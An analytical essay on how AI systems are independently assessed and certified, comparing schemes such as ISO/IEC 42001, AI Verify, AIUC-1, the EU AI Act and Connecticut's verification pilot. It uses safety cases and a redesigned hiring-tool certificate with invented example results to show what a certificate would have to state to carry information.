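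The assessor can check for substitution by sending some unannounced queries through an ordinary customer account. The Gujarat audits were weak on this point under both systems, because auditors scheduled their visits in advance and a plant could run its equipment more cleanly that day. The assessor could also compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model with one taken from the bank's live servers, though a fingerprint that the bank supplied itself would prove little.

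Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Code and model weights are valuable secrets, and loan files contain personal data. A bank can meet many of these concerns by having the assessor work on its premises and computers under a confidentiality agreement. But the agreement mustn't let the bank suppress the findings, because wider access would then inform only the assessor.

### Who qualifies as independent

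The most prominent commitment to outside assessment leaves these matters open. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

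1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as formalising the industry's self-regulation, though it leaves room for later laws. An assessor who reports to a board committee has some protection from the managers whose work they review. But the directors are still responsible for the company's success, and the committee has no power over the company's rivals, which may have hired a more lenient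 assessor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if buyers or governments demanded it. That is a reason to be more cautious about the remedy than about the criticism, which anyone can check by reading the one-page accord.

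Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent reviews of assessors' work. An assessor who had helped design a company's controls, for instance, would have to disclose it. These requirements are sensible, but a developer could still choose and pay its assessor. The certifier in Karachi had an accreditation agency above it, and Gujarat's auditors had to meet technical standards. Accreditation can screen out incompetent assessors, but those who remain may still be unwilling to fail a client.

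ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, has the same limit. It sets requirements, including auditor competence, for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which identifies income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality. Certifiers must manage that threat and must not also consult on a client's management system. But the client still pays, and meeting the standard doesn't qualify anyone to test whether a loan model is fair.

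Britain has treated outside assessment partly as an industry to grow. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology under the previous government, counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market. It valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and projected that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market.

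The roadmap also explores ways to support high-quality assessment. Broadly, a government can certify individual assessors, certify their methods or accredit their firms. Certifying people is useful when methods are still changing, but a qualified person can do careless work. Certifying methods makes results easier to compare, provided somebody has shown that the methods are valid. Accrediting firms puts the whole organisation under review, which may be too expensive for small ones. If developers keep choosing their assessors, a larger market will give them more choice, and competition could reward leniency as easily as quality.

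The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, considers both the technical and the institutional problems of AI assessment unsolved. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open challenge, partly because people disagree about which risks matter most. The group has set out eight factors it considers necessary for outside assessment to work, and treats independence from the developer as only part of the problem.

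The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The proposals it discusses range from private verification organisations, as in some state pilots, to a government body that approves AI systems before release. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools as an example of poor design, describing the law as too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

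An assessor could contribute to these failures by honestly answering too narrow a question, even if the scheme chose the assessor at random, paid a flat fee and rechecked their work. NIST answered too narrow a question in the years before it compared facial recognition errors between demographic groups.

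## What a certificate would have to say to carry information

A certificate is informative only if its reader can tell what would have made the system fail the assessment. Readers can't tell this from "certified responsible", even if the assessor was honest and saw everything. A more useful certificate would specify the claim, the evidence for it, who did the testing, how long the result is valid, and what happens if the system later falls short. Current schemes differ on all five points.

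### How existing schemes compare

| Scheme | Claim | Evidence | Who tests | How long it lasts | If the system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation manages its AI under set procedures | Policies, records and interviews | A certifier audits the organisation; nobody has to test a system | Usually three years, with yearly audits | The organisation corrects the fault or can lose the certificate |
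| AI Verify | Results only, with no overall verdict | Process checks on 11 principles, software tests on three | The developer, or someone it hires | No fixed period | No automatic consequence |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent meets more than 50 controls | Documents and simulated attacks | The standard's owner tests; a separate firm audits | A year, with quarterly retests | The owner helps the developer fix gaps before the audit |
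| EU AI Act, self-assessment | A high-risk system meets the law | The developer's own documentation | The developer | Until a substantial modification | Regulators can order corrections, impose fines or take the system off the market |
| EU AI Act, outside assessment | A high-risk system meets the law | Quality system and technical documentation | A body that a national authority has approved | At most four or five years | The body suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate unless the developer corrects the fault |

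ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. The organisation then chooses controls from a list of 38 and justifies any it leaves out. It also sets its own goals and decides which departments and systems the certificate covers. A bank that allowed its loan model to refuse up to 15 percent of creditworthy applicants, and stayed within that limit, could have an easier audit than one that aimed for 5 percent and missed. A buyer would learn more from the list of chosen controls and the scope statement than from the certificate.

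IEEE, a professional body for engineers, offers a certificate called *IEEE CertifAIEd* through its Standards Association. It is based on four ethical criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These overlap with three of the OECD principles but don't include robustness or safety, although IEEE calls the programme a mark of "ethical and trustworthy AI". IEEE also certifies professionals under the same name, so a buyer who sees it on a company's website should check whether it refers to a product or an employee.

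Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a testing framework with open-source software. Developers answer process questions on 11 principles and can run technical tests on fairness, explainability and robustness. The resulting report shows the measured gap between two groups but has no pass mark, so readers can decide whether the gap is acceptable. But developers can run the tests themselves, on data they chose, and keep an unflattering report private. One of the 11 principles covers inclusive growth and the environment, but AI Verify examines it only through process questions.

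The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Its tests check for false answers, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. According to Schellman, one of the auditors, AIUC first helps the developer fix any gaps, then tests the agent, and an auditor examines the evidence last. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar role for BSI, the British standards body, in auditing operational controls. But by the time AIUC runs the tests, it has already helped prepare the agent to pass them. Certifiers of management systems are not allowed to advise their clients in this way.

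Many software companies also have a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines their controls over security and sometimes privacy or reliability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. A Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, which is more than most certificates disclose. However, a company with effective security controls can still sell an agent that invents answers. A buyer with both a SOC 2 report and AIUC-1 results would have evidence about the company's controls and the agent's behaviour.

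*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' body that created SOC 2, and AIUC describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Business risk matters to the company buying an agent, but it may not include everything that matters to the people the agent deals with. For example, an unfair rejection can seriously harm a job applicant without harming the employer.

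### What the EU requires, and when

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. According to National Law Review, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

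Most developers of hiring and lending tools will assess their own systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out this rule for every category in Annex III except biometrics, where developers need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they fully apply recognised standards. Under *Annex VI*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the law, and checks that its design process and later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system.

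A CE mark on a hiring tool will usually mean that the developer vouches for it. This is still stronger assurance than a voluntary questionnaire, because regulators can demand the documents and fine a developer that breaks the law. A reader can also tell whether a notified body took part, because its identification number would follow the mark.

Even notified bodies start from paperwork. The European Commission's *Annex VII* has them examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, though they must run their own tests if the developer's don't satisfy them. Under the Commission's *Article 44*, their certificates can last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, and can be extended after reassessment. A model updated monthly would go through 48 versions in four years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system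 continues to learn in use, changes that the developer planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

The deferral also exempts a private employer's hiring tool from the requirements if it is on the market before 2 December 2027, and the exemption lasts until the tool's design changes significantly. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring and lending. When it decides, it must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm, which will require evidence of outcomes that developers' declarations won't supply.

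### An attempt to certify a real system

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) tested how a detailed catalogue works in practice. It applied one from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to the emotion-recognition software in RIOT, an art installation that shows a film about a riot. The software reads the viewer's face through a webcam to determine how the story continues.

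The system looked easy to assess because its emotion-recognition software, EmoPy, was open source and well documented, and its model had only 15,640 adjustable parameters. But the installation's makers hadn't disclosed which trained model they used or which emotions it could recognise. Autischer and colleagues had to assume that it was EmoPy's standard model, trained to recognise anger, fear, calm and surprise. An assessor could therefore have certified the wrong model even after reading all the published code.

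The catalogue has six dimensions, and Autischer and colleagues rated the risk as medium on four of them. To keep the work manageable, they examined only reliability and fairness in detail and left out data protection and human control. The attempt rightly ended without a certificate. They judged that the system could be certified for reliability if somebody improved the documentation and tested its robustness. Certifying it for fairness would be harder, because the developers had chosen neither a fairness measure nor groups to compare.

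Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, with near-duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer them. It also dealt only with documentation, not the code itself. That may help a company protect its secrets, but it leaves the assessor dependent on the company's description of its system.

Most of the gaps came from the choice of system. Its developers had stopped working on it years earlier. The lead developer answered questions, but some details were no longer clear. A company seeking a certificate could run the missing tests and try again. The attempt is therefore not evidence of how often certification fails, but it shows why a certificate must identify the exact model in use.

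### Arguments instead of lists

A developer can use a checklist to show that certain safeguards exist, but in a safety case it has to argue that they are enough for a stated use. Regulators and armed forces have long required safety cases for dangerous equipment such as oil platforms and military aircraft. A good one contains a claim, an argument for it, evidence, and any counter-evidence that might defeat it.

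Suppose a bank wants its customer-service agent to make payments, and decides that no more than one payment in 10,000 may go to the wrong account. A very small safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** At most one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account.
- **Argument:** The agent sometimes misreads account numbers, but a separate program holds each payment until the customer confirms the recipient's name. Customers will catch nearly all the mistakes.
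- **Evidence:** The agent misread 0.3 percent of account numbers in tests. Engineers tried 3,000 times to get a payment past the program without confirmation, and never succeeded.
- **Counter-evidence:** In a trial, the bank showed 200 customers a wrong name, and 12 of them (6 percent) confirmed it anyway.

The counter-evidence defeats the claim. If the agent misreads 0.3 percent of account numbers and customers miss 6 percent of those mistakes, 1.8 payments in 10,000 will go to the wrong account (0.003 × 0.06). Yet this design would pass the checklist question "Does a person confirm every payment?" The bank could add an automatic check that the name matches the account, then measure the error rate again.

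A critic can also see and test the argument's assumption that the agent's mistakes and the customers' mistakes are unrelated. Both might be more common when two recipients have similar names, in which case the true rate would be higher than 1.8.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The strongest evidence against relying on safety cases comes from a military accident. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for this type of aircraft. The Ministry of Defence had overseen the work, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

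Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the accident for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. BAE Systems handed it over with about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved.

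An AI developer could easily do the same. It might start from the belief that its hiring tool is fair because nobody has complained, then collect only the evidence that supports this. A long, well-organised document could impress a buyer more than a questionnaire would, without being more reliable. The Nimrod's independent adviser didn't prevent the failure either.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the equipment. Defenders of safety cases can add that a written argument gives critics something specific to challenge. Anyone who doubts the bank's case can repeat the trial with customers, whereas a tick beside "human oversight" doesn't describe a test they could repeat.

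I find this reply convincing only if someone is assigned to attack the argument. A scheme owner could pay a second assessor to look for counter-evidence, and publish whatever remains unresolved. The choice between safety cases and checklists still rests mostly on reasoning and accident reports, not on trials like those of the surgical checklist. The two can also work together, with the checklist confirming that engineers completed a routine step and the safety case explaining why the step matters.

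### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has written several of these ideas into law. Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot in which the state approves up to five "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. Under the act, the pilot runs for three years, from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030, not the four years reported in Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*.

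The act requires each organisation that applies to name the risks it will check and propose an acceptable level for each, rather than listing requirements for AI models itself. The organisation must also propose measurable indicators, target levels and the data behind those targets, and explain how it will check that verified models continue to meet them. An application that offered only to verify "responsible AI" would therefore be incomplete. The state's Department of Consumer Protection then agrees the scope and minimum standards with each organisation in writing.

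The rules on change and failure are unusually specific:

- Verifiers must have procedures for reassessing a model, and if necessary suspending its verification, after a material change to its training data, intended use or the setting in which people use it.
- The state can remove a verifier if a verified model causes the type of harm that the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.
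- A developer can use its verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but only for the specific risk that the verification covers. It can't use it against the state's own enforcement.
- A developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required.

These limits on legal use are sensible. A company that had passed a test for data leaks, for instance, couldn't present the result as evidence that its product was safe for children.

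The act is weaker on verifiers' incentives. Applicants must describe their policies on independence and conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't stop developers from choosing and paying their verifier. With up to five verifiers proposing their own limits, a developer could look for the one with the easiest limit to meet. The state could prevent this by requiring the same limit whenever two verifiers cover the same risk.

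The pilot may also produce little evidence before the state has to judge it. The department must evaluate the programme by 31 December 2028, 18 months after it starts, and in that time it must approve verifiers and they must assess models. The act provides no dedicated money, and the department must run the pilot "within available appropriations". But the evaluation may consider whether verifiers met their targets for preventing harm, which few voluntary schemes have had to show.

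### Rewriting a Gold certificate

Consider the statement "this hiring tool is certified responsible, Gold". Below is what a more informative certificate might say about a hypothetical tool, with invented results. It would begin with the terms that apply to every claim:

- **Version:** 4.2, with the settings that the assessor recorded.
- **Use and population:** choosing whom to interview for call-centre jobs in Ireland, among people who apply in English.
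- **Date:** tested in September 2026; valid until 30 September 2027 at the latest.
- **Assessor:** a named firm that the scheme owner chose by lot and paid a flat fee, with no other income from the developer.
- **Earlier attempts:** version 4.1 failed the test of selection rates in May 2026.

It would then list each claim with its own threshold and result:

| Claim | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
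| The tool selects women and men at similar rates | The lower rate is at least 85% of the higher, even after allowing for sampling error | 42% of 2,000 women and 45% of 2,000 men; a ratio of 93% (range 87% to 100%) |
| Reformatting a CV seldom changes the decision | At most 1% of decisions change | 12 of 3,000 changed (0.4%; upper bound 0.65%) |
| Rejected applicants understand the reason | At least 70% can identify the requirement they missed | 304 of 400 could (76%, give or take 4 points) |
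| Applicants can get errors corrected | The employer corrects at least 80% of planted errors within 14 days and reverses at most 5% of sound rejections | 180 of 200 errors corrected; 4 of 200 sound rejections reversed |
| The employer can trace each decision | Records exist for at least 98% of decisions | Records found for all 300 decisions checked |

The certificate would also state what it doesn't cover. This one doesn't compare ethnic groups, because the employers hold too little data, and it doesn't show whether the people selected were good at the job. An employer hiring nurses would know not to rely on it.

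The certificate no longer has a "Gold" rating because there is no total score. If the tool failed on selection rates, excellent records couldn't make up for it, and the failure would appear on the certificate. Employers could still compare two tools, as long as the scheme owner set the same measures and thresholds for both.

A claim limited to the tested employers can still mislead if the developer chooses them. Suppose ten employers use the tool and the developer offers the assessor only the three with the best results. Every number on the certificate could be correct even though most applicants faced worse odds than those reported. The scheme owner should select the employers from the developer's full customer list and state what share of all the tool's applicants the test covered.

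### When to withdraw it

The last part of the certificate would state its limits and the grounds for suspending or withdrawing it. It would lapse if the developer changed the model or the recorded settings, and it wouldn't cover an employer who used the tool for other jobs. The scheme owner would withdraw it if the developer had hidden relevant evidence, and suspend it if the ratio of selection rates in real use fell below 80 percent.

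The suspension rule needs a minimum sample. If an employer checked the ratio every quarter with only 100 women and 100 men, it would fall below 80 percent by chance in about one of every six quarters, even if the tool still selected 42 percent of women and 45 percent of men on average. The certificate would more likely than not be suspended within a year, although nothing had changed. With 2,000 of each, as in the original test, a false alarm would be very unlikely. A small employer would have to combine its figures with those of other employers or check less often.

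All this costs more than a questionnaire. A developer that can't afford every test could buy a certificate covering only two of the claims, and anyone who knew the standard list would see that the other three were missing.

### Which OECD principles survive

| OECD principle | What a bounded certificate can cover | What it has to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Energy use per thousand applications | Inclusive growth, well-being and wider effects on inequality |
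| 1.2 Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | A named gap between named groups; specific privacy promises, such as deleting CVs after six months | Fairness in general, the rule of law and democratic values |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Whether people know that AI is in use, understand a decision and can get errors corrected | Whether an explanation covers every factor that influenced the decision |
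| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Failure rates under stated conditions; whether staff can shut the system down | Protection against attacks that nobody has tried |
| 1.5 Accountability | Records, named responsibilities and responses to complaints | Whether the organisation will accept blame when that is expensive |

Transparency and accountability lose the least meaning when turned into claims that can be certified, because an assessor can watch people do much of what they require. Fairness and robustness can be certified only as specific measurements, which don't capture their general meaning.

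Almost none of the inclusive growth principle can be certified, and better measurement of the tool wouldn't help much. Suppose an employer with 50 vacancies starts using the hiring tool and hires ten more long-term unemployed people than before. An assessor could verify that number. But the number of vacancies hasn't changed, so ten other applicants didn't get jobs there. Whether the change reduced inequality depends on who they were and where they found work instead. An economist might be able to estimate the effect by comparing whole regions, but an assessor examining one tool could not.

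Outcome-oriented certification, the approach Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour, also faces this difficulty when the benefit it is meant to reward depends on people who never used the system. A hospital can at least count the patients whose disease a diagnostic tool caught earlier. For the hiring tool, the honest course is to leave inclusive growth off the certificate and state that the certificate covers parts of principles 1.2 to 1.5 in the 2024 text.
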